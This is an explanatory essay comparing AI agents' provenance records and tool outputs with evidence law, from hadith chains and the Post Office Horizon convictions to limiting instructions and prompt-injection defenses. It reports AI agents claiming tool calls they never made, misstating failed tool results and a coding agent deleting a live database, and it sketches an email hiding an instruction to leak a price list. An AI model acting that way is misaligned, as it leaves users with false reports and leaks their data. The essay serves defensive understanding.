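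Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much stronger models on work closer to what agents do in an office. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, with pairs of editing instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in date order, which would reproduce the original ledger if done perfectly. Each instruction went to a fresh session, much as one agent hands a file to another.

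After ten of these round trips, the documents from Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 73.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 for GPT-5.4. All 19 models averaged about 50. Newer models have since replaced these, and scores were rising quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before that of GPT-5.4, scored 14.7.

Most round trips left a document nearly intact, but a few lowered its score by 10 points or more, and those few accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. These severe failures were also not independent. They occurred in 13.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on the first round trip. If every later trip had carried the same risk independently, about 77 percent of runs would have had at least one after ten trips (1 − 0.863¹⁰), but only 49.7 percent did. Some documents and edits are probably much harder than others,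 so a developer who multiplies an average error rate along a chain may overestimate the damage to most documents and underestimate it for the hard ones.

Testing only one or two steps can also be misleading. GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1 after one round trip, but they finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations, such as a wrong figure in a ledger, are harder for a reader to notice because they leave no gap.

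The best remedy is to keep the chain short. If the manager wants a one-page version of a ten-page contract summary, the model should write it from the contract. If the model condenses the longer summary instead, it will preserve that summary's mistakes and may add new ones.

### Grading each transmitter

Islamic scholars worked on a similar problem for centuries. After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, reports of what he had said, called hadith, passed from person to person, and some were mistaken or invented. Scholars required each report to come with its isnād, a complete list of the people who had transmitted it. They graded each transmitter's honesty and precision in biographical records. A single weak transmitter or gap lowered the grade of the entire chain, but independent chains could raise a report's grade. Scholars judged the content separately, because even reliable transmitters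 can pass on a flawed text.

Raja's framework, published in July 2026, treats websites, extraction programs and AI models as transmitters of a claim. Software gives each chain of transmitters the grade of its weakest member and checks whether the claim contradicts what the system already holds. Depending on both results, the software serves the claim to users, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it.

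Raja compares this weakest-link rule to Rule 805, and neither accounts for the length of the chain. A chain of four steps that are each 95 percent reliable gets the same grade as a single such step, although only about 81 percent of claims come through all four steps intact. Raja recognizes that errors compound when a claim passes through the same lossy program twice, but they also compound across four different programs. A developer could correct for this by lowering the grade as the chain gets longer.

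Before testing the framework on the 20,000 textbook claims, Raja corrupted some of them by swapping digits, reversing signs or dropping words such as "not." Four simulated transmitters had fault rates of 1, 2, 15 and 18 percent. The system used 30 percent of the claims to grade the transmitters and the other 14,001 to test the results.

The software quarantined 4,057 test claims, or 29 percent, which was every claim whose chain included a transmitter it had graded "rejected." It applied its rule correctly, but the rule may not be a good one, because the rejected transmitter corrupted only about 15 percent of what it handled. Most of the quarantined claims were therefore probably sound.

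The system graded three of the four transmitters correctly but never graded the worst, an old extraction program with an 18 percent fault rate. Raja attributes this to a shortage of claims from that program in the grading sample, made worse by separate grading in each of five areas of physics. The shortage is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that extraction programs were assigned to claims uniformly at random, which should have given the old program as many claims as any other. Because the framework puts chains with ungraded transmitters in a middle category, it treated claims from the worst transmitter more leniently than claims from the second worst.

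Raja also planned to compare the framework with a simpler system that chose claims by a confidence score. Any system can avoid errors by serving only a few safe claims, so the plan was to compare error rates when both served the same share of claims, at five levels from 20 to 90 percent. The simpler system reached every level, with error rates of 15 to 16 percent. The framework never served more than 4.8 percent of claims, or about 670. None of those was corrupted, but the framework reached none of the five levels, so Raja calls the result inconclusive.

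The obstacle was the program that checked content, which compared words instead of meanings and returned "unverifiable" for most ordinary prose. The framework sent those claims to a human reviewer unless every transmitter had the top grade. Even a matched comparison would have had problems. The simpler system's confidence scores did not reflect the damage to the claims because they dated from before Raja corrupted them. The simulation also assumed that the human reviewer never made a mistake, which may explain part of the framework's perfect record.

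Raja tested corroboration separately. The software counts two chains as independent if they share no transmitter, model family or original source. Hadith scholars looked for the same kind of overlap, and had a word, *madār*, for a person through whom apparently separate chains all passed. The software upgraded all 104 matching pairs of statements from two textbooks with different authors and publishers, but two textbooks can meet the rule for independence and still repeat the same long-standing mistake. In another test, Raja paired English Wikipedia with Simple English Wikipedia. The two have separate communities of editors, but people often write the Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones.

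### Keeping a record of what agents relied on

All of these methods require a provenance chain, the ordered record of every source, program and model that a claim passed through before reaching the reader. Agents complicate this record because they also make decisions and report on their own work, in addition to passing on claims.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, software that records which policies and facts an agent's decision depends on. In one test, an ordinary RAG system and two versions of MATRIX each handled five scenarios three times, and all three systems chose the right action every time. In six of its 15 runs, however, the ordinary system cited documents that did not govern the decision, such as a research note with no authority. One version of MATRIX never did this, and the other did it twice. The ordinary system's six errors came from just two scenarios,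 each run three times, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

In another test, an agent setting up a new vendor claimed to have completed a required privacy agreement but lacked the evidence needed for the task. The ordinary workflow accepted the claim in all three runs, even though the model had already reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open until it received valid evidence. A second agent that received only the word "completed" would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

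A provenance chain also helps when a source changes. After Salas altered one privacy policy, MATRIX used its records to find the work that depended on that policy and repeated three tasks across three runs. A system without those records repeated all 18 as a precaution. If the manager's company and the supplier amended clause 14, a similar record would let the company find every summary and answer based on the old wording.

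One of MATRIX's rules did badly when Salas tried it on new material. The rule blocked decisions if the file lacked certain kinds of document. Of 30 case files that AI agents had prepared without seeing the rule, it correctly blocked all 23 incomplete ones but also blocked all 7 complete ones.

Even an accurate list of citations may omit sources that affected the answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model 7,405 questions that required facts from more than one document. It scored 71.55 percent for citing the right documents, but only 53.53 percent of its answers were correct. For one question, on whether two film directors had the same nationality, they reran the model with each of the ten retrieved documents removed in turn. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones noticeably changed the output.

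That example is weaker than it looks, because the method sets its threshold so that about half the documents count as influential. The model could cite no more than two, so some uncited documents were almost certain to qualify. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because a model processes everything in its context window. A provenance chain should therefore list every document in the window, including those the answer does not cite. The manager could then at least find out whether the employee's email was in the other system's context window when it wrote "Early termination: yes, 90 days."

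## Tool results as machine-made records

Many entries in an agent's provenance chain have no human author. If the manager's agent queries a courier's system to find a truck, the answer comes from a GPS receiver and some software, and nobody has vouched for it. Courts have dealt with such output for decades, and in England their willingness to trust it contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

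### Output that no person asserted

US courts usually hold that machine output is not hearsay, because only a person can be a declarant. This applies only to what the machine itself produced. If a clerk types "arrived March 9" into a database and software later prints the entry, the printout still contains the clerk's statement and needs a hearsay exception. If a sensor at the gate records the arrival, the record contains no statement by a person.

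A single tool result can combine human entries with machine output. A report that 14 of the supplier's 60 deliveries came late depends on dates that clerks typed and a calculation that software performed. An agent that receives only the number 14 cannot tell whether a clerk or the software might have made a mistake.

A party that offers machine output must still authenticate it. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do so with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result." For the delivery report, a database administrator might explain how the software compares each arrival with its deadline and how her team tests the software. Showing that the process is accurate goes further than ordinary authentication, which does not require proof that an item's contents are true.

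### The debate over Rule 901(b)(9)

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the other examples in Rule 901(b) authenticate a particular item, while this one validates a system that can generate any number of items. Because this example is in the authentication rule, the system's accuracy has to meet only the lenient Rule 104(b) standard. In an October 2025 memo, Daniel Capra agreed that the rule conflates authenticity with reliability, but he advised against repealing it for now because courts may need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

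An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, looks at how courts have used the rule. A search of two legal databases for federal opinions on it from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 found only 19. None concerned a scale or a blood pressure machine. Almost all involved more complex technology, such as phones, computers and GPS.

The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. In ten of the other 17, the court found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, anyway. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate evidence. These results suggest that repealing the rule would cause little disruption, but the sample probably misses most routine uses because judges seldom write opinions about undisputed evidence.

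In some of the opinions, courts also confuse the two questions. A Louisiana federal court considering Google Earth screenshots of a roof relied on an earlier ruling that a party would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy." Showing that the screenshots came from Google Earth should have been enough to authenticate them. A New York federal court declined to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability. The confusion made authentication harder in these cases, whereas Imwinkelried worries that it makes reliability too easy to prove.

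The essay nevertheless recommends keeping the rule for now. The revised draft of Rule 707 covers only AI, so repeal could leave ordinary software output with no reliability check when a lay witness presents it. The Eighth Circuit, for example, accepted a witness's testimony about an Apple AirTag that had tracked missing mail, though the witness did not know how the device worked internally. That may be safe for an AirTag, because anyone can check its reported position against its real one, but it is much less safe for accounting software whose errors look exactly like theft.

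### Section 69 and the Horizon convictions

England once had a stricter rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party offering a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the section.

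In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone typing in wrong data, which the section did little to catch. Courts would instead presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was contrary evidence. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the commission counted computers as mechanical instruments. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that its prosecutions might fail on section 69's technical requirements.

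Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the sub-postmaster who ran it was generally expected to make up the difference. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting based on computer evidence.

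A defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the software might not have worked correctly, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it had. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her 2010 trial that Horizon could be wrong, but her lawyers struggled to get the data they needed to show it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

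The faults became clear only after 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. They proved that Horizon was not robust and could create unexplained shortfalls, as Computer Weekly recounts. The High Court ruled on the system in 2019. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

Computer records can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, or 144,000 a year, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99 percent of the time, but it creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 14, any given shortfall is as likely to come from a fault as from theft. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because prosecutors pick accounts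 that show shortfalls, and that group includes all the false ones.

Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. According to the New Law Journal, the ministry attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The section was also easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the store's tills had been working properly. A Post Office manager could have testified similarly about Horizon. Giving defendants the records of known faults would probably have protected them better than a general assurance that the computer worked.

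### Attempts to change the presumption

The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a plagiarism detector. The reform would exclude evidence that a device merely captures, including text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readouts. Breathalyzer readouts are an odd fit for this group, because a breathalyzer calculates an alcohol level from a sample of breath.

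Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February, then withdrew the proposal. Her narrower amendment in March would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, apparently because the minister was expected to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House he had left a meeting with the minister believing she would do so. He also quoted the minister's letter describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and remarked that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

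The bill became law on May 8, 2026, according to UK Parliament, without either amendment. Meanwhile, the first appeal over Capture, the faulty program that some branches used before Horizon, was heading to the Court of Appeal. In the March debate, also in Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

### Four ways an agent's report can be wrong

An ordinary agent also relies on a presumption that computers work, because nothing in the basic loop checks a tool result before the model uses it. The agent can introduce errors too. Suppose the manager asks it to count the supplier's late deliveries and, if there are more than ten, email the supplier a complaint. Apart from any errors caused by instructions hidden in the tool results, its report to her could be wrong in four ways, some of which would be easier to detect than others from a log of its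 tool calls.

| Failure | Example | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns wrong or stale data | The database has not updated since Friday and returns 13 late deliveries instead of 14 | Only that the tool returned 13 |
| The agent misreads a correct result | The tool returns the first 10 of 14 rows, and the agent reports 10 late deliveries | A note that there were more rows |
| The agent reports a call it never made | "I checked these dates against the warehouse log" | No such call |
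| The agent claims success after an error | The email fails, but the agent says it sent the complaint | The error message |

Wrong or stale data is the hardest of these to measure, because nothing in the agent's transcript looks unusual. Horizon is a better guide to this failure than any benchmark. The arithmetic of false shortfalls also applies to agents, because they often act only on unusual results. If an agent reports a problem whenever the count exceeds ten, a fault that occasionally doubles the count will rarely affect the database's overall accuracy but could cause many of the reports. The agent should therefore check a result against a second source before acting on it.

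Yu and colleagues, who developed TRACER, came close to measuring how often models misread tool results. They gave models a question about an image and the results of earlier tool calls, and allowed no further calls. ChatGPT-4o answered correctly 56 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76 percent. Some questions also required arithmetic or several steps of reasoning, so not every failure was a misreading. All three models are well behind today's best.

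Visible errors were common when the same models made their own calls. ChatGPT-4o made 2,003 calls, 1,804 of which produced errors, and its answers were less accurate than when it had no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calls produced errors 28 percent of the time, and tools doubled its accuracy from 27 to 54 percent. Access to tools therefore does not guarantee a better-grounded answer.

The best-known evidence of invented tool use comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have used Python to generate a large prime number and check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation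 on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one cause might be that the model's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context window, so when asked how it had produced a number, it generated a plausible story.

OpenAI tested the related problem of failed tools for its GPT-5 system card, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. Researchers disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return error codes, then checked whether the model admitted it could not do the task. The deception rate in the browsing test was 61 percent for o3 and 11 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8 percent of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. These rates include other kinds of deception, and they are lower because most conversations do not involve a broken tool.

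The problem persisted in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, mentions occasional cases in which the model misrepresented the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected.

### Why a log is better than the agent's account

An automatic log easily meets two of the conditions for a business record, because it is made at the time of the event and as a matter of routine. The software that runs an agent's tools can record every call as it finishes, with the inputs, the full result and any error message, before anyone knows which calls will matter. An automatic entry needs no hearsay exception, but prompt and routine recording is still a good reason to trust it.

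An agent writes its report after the tool has run, and the report depends on what remains in the context window. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried to reverse it anyway and recovered the data. The agent's report was a prediction of what such a system could usually do, much like testimony from a witness without personal knowledge.

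On long tasks, many developers have a model summarize the earlier steps to save space, which removes detail the final report may need. Salas tested this with a history about four times the allowed length. The history contained two corrections, and a model had to recover the exact records connected to the second. It succeeded in all 120 runs when software retrieved the relevant records from a log, but in only 8 of 120 when it worked from model-written summaries. A plain-prose version of the logged records worked as well as the structured one, so the benefit came from having complete records.

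In a later test with a shorter history, the summary preserved the important fact in all three runs. But an agent that has only the summary cannot tell when an important fact is missing.

A log deserves this trust only if the agent cannot edit it. Horizon's records lacked similar protection. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, so the Post Office could hold a sub-postmaster responsible for someone else's change. Salas's software, MATRIX, only adds entries to its log. If an agent fails a task and then succeeds, both attempts stay on record. If it uses up its retries, the software refers the task to a person instead of accepting the agent's last claim of success.

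Ordinary software could apply the same principle to the manager's complaint. Before the agent could report that it had sent the email, the software would check the log for a successful call to the email tool. This would catch invented calls and ignored errors without another model's judgment. But the developer would have to define success carefully, because an email server may accept a message that later bounces. The log would then contain a success and, perhaps an hour later, a failure.

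A log of the call also cannot correct the tool's error, because it would only record that the database returned 13. The agent could catch the stale data only if the log entry included the date the database was last updated and the agent compared that date with the period the manager asked about.

### Exact quotations from tool results

Few managers will read a log with hundreds of entries. TRACER, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, gives them less to read. It attaches a record to each sentence, with a label such as "quotation" and a passage from the tool result. For example, the sentence "Fourteen deliveries arrived late" might carry the text "late_count: 14" and the identity of the call that returned it. The instructions used to create the training examples required the passage to match the tool result character by character.

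Software can easily check an exact match by searching for the passage in the logged result, whereas a person or another model would need to judge a paraphrase. An exact match doesn't show whether the passage supports the sentence, so Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge that.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter model first on examples and then by rewarding its answers:

reward = C × T × (1 + 0.5 × S)

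*C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *T* is 1 if every record passes the checks and 0 if any fails. *S* is the share of the model's tool calls that its answer cites. A correct, fully traceable answer that cites two of four calls scores 1.25, but including one invented quotation would reduce its score to 0.

TRACER's trained model answered 78.2 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 54.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, but it had the advantage of training on more than 10,000 similar examples. A fairer comparison is with the same small model trained to use tools without recording its sources, which scored 70.9 percent. Adding the records to the training examples raised accuracy to 73.6 percent, and the reward stage raised it to 78.2 percent. The final model also made 30 percent fewer tool calls than the one trained without records.

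The share of answers whose records passed every check rose from 77.5 percent before the reward stage to 93.6 percent after it, but it is harder to tell why. When the researchers removed *T*, the part of the reward meant to enforce traceability, the share was still 91.7 percent. Removing *S*, which was meant to discourage unnecessary calls, reduced the share more, to 87.3 percent. Citing fewer, more useful calls may have improved the records' accuracy more than punishing false records did.

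The published instructions also number the calls inconsistently. "GoogleSearch_3" means a search made at the third step of the task in the instructions for creating examples, but the third Google search in the instructions for the judge. A judge that followed its instructions literally would reject many correct records, so the high scores suggest that it did not. Ordinary software would have followed them literally, which is a good reason to use it to check the identity of each call.

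Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record does not prove that the model used the quoted result, so the difference between citation support and citation faithfulness remains. The tests also covered only seven tools, and a business task could go wrong in other ways. If the agent misspelled the supplier's name, the database might return "0 results," and the agent could accurately quote that result as proof that no deliveries were late. The record should therefore include the search as well as the result.

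Even with both, the quotation is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. If the count came from the supplier's tracking system, the supplier would control the evidence about its own performance, as the Post Office did when it claimed shortfalls from its sub-postmasters. The agent should compare that count with the company's warehouse log before the manager relies on it in a dispute.

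## Documents that contain instructions

A tool can return accurate data and still cause harm if part of the text reads as an instruction. Suppose the manager's agent opens an email from the supplier to find a delivery date, and near the bottom is an instruction for any AI system reading it to reply with the company's price list. The date may be correct, but the agent might also send the price list.

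### Words that do something

Evidence law separates words that assert a fact, such as "The truck left at noon," from words that do something, such as "Send the truck at noon." Lawyers call orders, offers and threats verbal acts, and an order is not hearsay when a party introduces it only to show that someone gave it. If a company fired a clerk for releasing a shipment without permission, he could produce his supervisor's note reading "Release the valves today." The supervisor's memory and honesty would not matter, because the note makes no claim that could be false.

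An instruction can also imply a fact. "Release the valves that passed inspection," for example, implies that some valves passed. If a company offered a note containing that instruction to prove that the valves had passed, the hearsay rule would probably apply.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems, where a message "is not inherently an instruction or data." In its example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) forbids an agent to share project details outside the organization, and the agent then opens an email. Depending on the context, that email may be only information or may amount to an order to share those details.

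### Evidence admitted for one purpose

A court can admit an item for one purpose only, as with the email warning about the shelf. Under Rule 105, as printed in the US Code's *Rule 105* (2012), the judge must then, "on timely request," restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. Lawyers call this a limiting instruction. According to their note in the US Code (2010), the drafters chose wording that would not imply such instructions are always enough.

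The leading case in which an instruction to ignore evidence was not enough is the US Supreme Court's *Bruton v. United States* (1968). Prosecutors tried George Bruton and William Evans together for armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and named Bruton as his partner. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jurors to consider the confession against Evans but ignore it when deciding Bruton's guilt, and they convicted both men. An appeals court threw out Evans's conviction because the confession was inadmissible even against him, but upheld Bruton's because of the instruction. Evans was acquitted at his retrial.

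The Supreme Court reversed Bruton's conviction. It accepted that jurors can often set evidence aside, but here they would have had to believe that Evans committed the robbery with Bruton while ignoring the obvious conclusion that Bruton committed it with Evans. The Court quoted a California opinion saying that a jury cannot "segregate evidence into separate intellectual boxes." According to that opinion, this is harder than disregarding a confession altogether, because the confession remains in the case. Nobody could know whether Bruton's jurors had obeyed the judge, but the Court thought the risk that they had not was too great and the consequences too serious.

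When an instruction is not enough, the judge can exclude the confession, order separate trials or have the prosecutors redact it. Exclusion loses evidence that may be good against the person who confessed. Separate trials cost more and may make witnesses testify twice. Redaction costs less, but jurors can often fill in what is missing. In 1998 the Court rejected a confession that a detective had read aloud with the word "deleted" in place of the defendant's name, because jurors could guess whose name it was by looking at the defense table.

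The US Supreme Court was more accepting of redaction in *Samia v. United States* (2023). Carl Stillwell had told federal agents that he was driving a van when Adam Samia shot a woman in it. At their joint trial, an agent repeated the confession but replaced Samia's name with phrases such as "the other person." The jurors already knew from the prosecution's opening statement that Samia was the alleged gunman. Six justices held that the redaction and a limiting instruction were sufficient, and considered separate trials too great a burden. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan imagined a man confessing that he and "a woman" had committed a robbery, while the only woman on trial sat near him.

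### Whether jurors follow instructions

Many judges have doubted that limiting instructions work. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers knew the idea to be "unmitigated fiction." Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that the doubters have overstated their case. He lists 33 published experiments on mock jurors. The instruction worked in some, had no detectable effect in others, and backfired in five, perhaps by drawing attention to the evidence. The reason given to jurors sometimes mattered. In one experiment, they disregarded a wiretap when told that it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when told that the police had obtained it illegally.

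Sklansky also found design flaws that make instructions look less effective than they are. For example, *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (Wissler and Saks, 1985) tested whether mock jurors would follow an instruction to use a defendant's criminal record only to judge his credibility as a witness. The jurors also used it to judge his guilt. But the comparison group had never heard about the record, so the experiment could not show whether the instruction reduced the record's influence, only whether it eliminated it. The jurors also did not deliberate. In another experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared wholly effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not.

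*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies covering 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably influenced verdicts, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. This fits Sklansky's conclusion that instructions probably work, but imperfectly.

### Where prompt injection resembles Bruton

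Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that a model follows as an instruction, although its user never gave that instruction. The problem resembles *Bruton* because the system needs the text for one purpose but must not use it for another. The manager's agent has to read the supplier's email to find the delivery date, so it cannot discard the email.

Bruton's jurors might have given Evans's words too much weight as evidence, but a juror who read "convict the defendant" in a letter would not think the letter's author had authority over the trial. A model can make that mistake, because the document and the model's actual instructions share its context window. Unlike the planted documents discussed earlier, a document containing hostile instructions need not say anything false.

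If software redacted every sentence that looks like a command before the model processed a document, it would remove needed text from contracts, which are full of commands. For example, if clause 14 reads "Send written notice to the address below," the manager needs that sentence.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Some defenses train the model to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one such defense, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. A typical version ranks the system prompt first, then the user, the conversation history and tool results. This resembles a limiting instruction, because the hostile text stays in the context window and the developer relies on training to keep the model from obeying it.

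*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of priority, with the platform's rules at the top and tool outputs at the bottom. The model has to learn which level takes priority in each of the 10 possible pairs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more.

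Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, found that even leading models often violate the instruction hierarchy. Their remedy, which needs no further training, finds the parts of a model where lower-ranked text most influences the next word, then weakens the stored signals from that text and strengthens those from higher-ranked text. In tests with conflicting instructions, this raised the share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction from under 18 percent to as much as 92 percent. That is a large improvement, but even the best result leaves a failure rate of 8 percent, which is high for an agent that can send email.

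A ranking also does not block every hostile instruction. Under the five-level definition, a model follows the higher of two conflicting instructions, but follows both if they are compatible. The manager's request for a delivery date does not conflict with the email's request for a price list, so a model that applied the definition literally would give her the date and send the supplier the prices. A stranger's email should have no authority over the agent, not merely the lowest rank.

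### How often attacks succeed

Developers usually combine training with other safeguards, such as software that scans incoming text for attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against three Claude models in tests published by their developer, Anthropic. The figures for the second and third models come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Without extra safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
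| Opus 4.5 | Web browser, automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer operated through its screen, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The tests differ too much to show a trend, but they do show that safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In the browser test, attackers had a success rate of 2.0 percent against the older Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards, compared with 8.0 percent against Opus 4.5 on its own. The type of attacker matters too. Professional testers attacking Opus 4.8 in a browser had a success rate of about 31 percent before safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

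Persistence also helps attackers. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 in the screen test succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight of them would have been enough to reach 79 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

Attackers actually needed 200 attempts to reach that level, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Still, the success of repeated attempts is a good reason to demand more of a model than of a jury. A trial lawyer cannot test hundreds of versions of an argument on the same jury to find one that makes it ignore the judge, but an attacker can do this with a model.

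Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, whose safety report Anthropic published in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. "Solved" is too strong, since a perfect record on 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate for attacks of up to about 2.3 percent. OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model behind both was the company's most robust yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

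### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

The other family of defenses separates the part of a system that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the manager asks her agent to find the supplier's current address in recent emails and send a draft notice there.

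1. A planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program: search the emails, extract the address, send the draft to it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which cannot call tools or give the planning model instructions, reads the emails and extracts the address. The software stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
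4. Before sending anything, the software checks the call, its inputs and their labels against a policy, which allows or denies it.

An order hidden in an email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. This is like a separate trial, where the second jury can't misuse a confession it hasn't heard. The hidden text could still make the second model return a false address, which is why the labels matter. A policy could use them to block any notice to an address found only in an email, unless the manager approves it.

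*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits the tools and systems an agent can use. An agent that is allowed to send email can still email a secret from inside its sandbox, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less capable and more expensive to run. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. It also processed nearly three times as much text on a typical task. Tasks are especially difficult when the next step depends on what a document says. If the manager writes "Do what the legal department's email asks," the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email.

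*Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that the programs are hard to check fully before they run, because they use a version of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to predict where information will go. The protection also works better for actions than for answers. If an email falsely says that the contract allows termination on ninety days' notice, the second model can extract "ninety days" and the manager will still get the wrong answer.

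Developers can use both approaches. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft marks untrusted text to distinguish it from instructions and has developed FIDES, a system that controls where information can flow. An assistant that only answers questions can probably rely on training and filters, especially if its user checks the sources. An agent that pays invoices or sends legal notices is closer to *Bruton*, because one failure could be serious and an instruction may not prevent it. Such an agent should have the stronger separation, even if it completes fewer tasks as a result.

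### Who may give an agent orders

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others, including whose orders they should follow. The person who acts is the agent, and the person she acts for is the principal. Evidence law has no rule for deciding whose orders to follow, since jurors already know that they take instructions from the judge.

An agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with her. If a company makes someone its purchasing manager, a supplier can usually hold the company to an ordinary order she places, even if the order exceeds a $10,000 limit her boss privately set. But the appearance of authority has to come from the company, so a person can't gain apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

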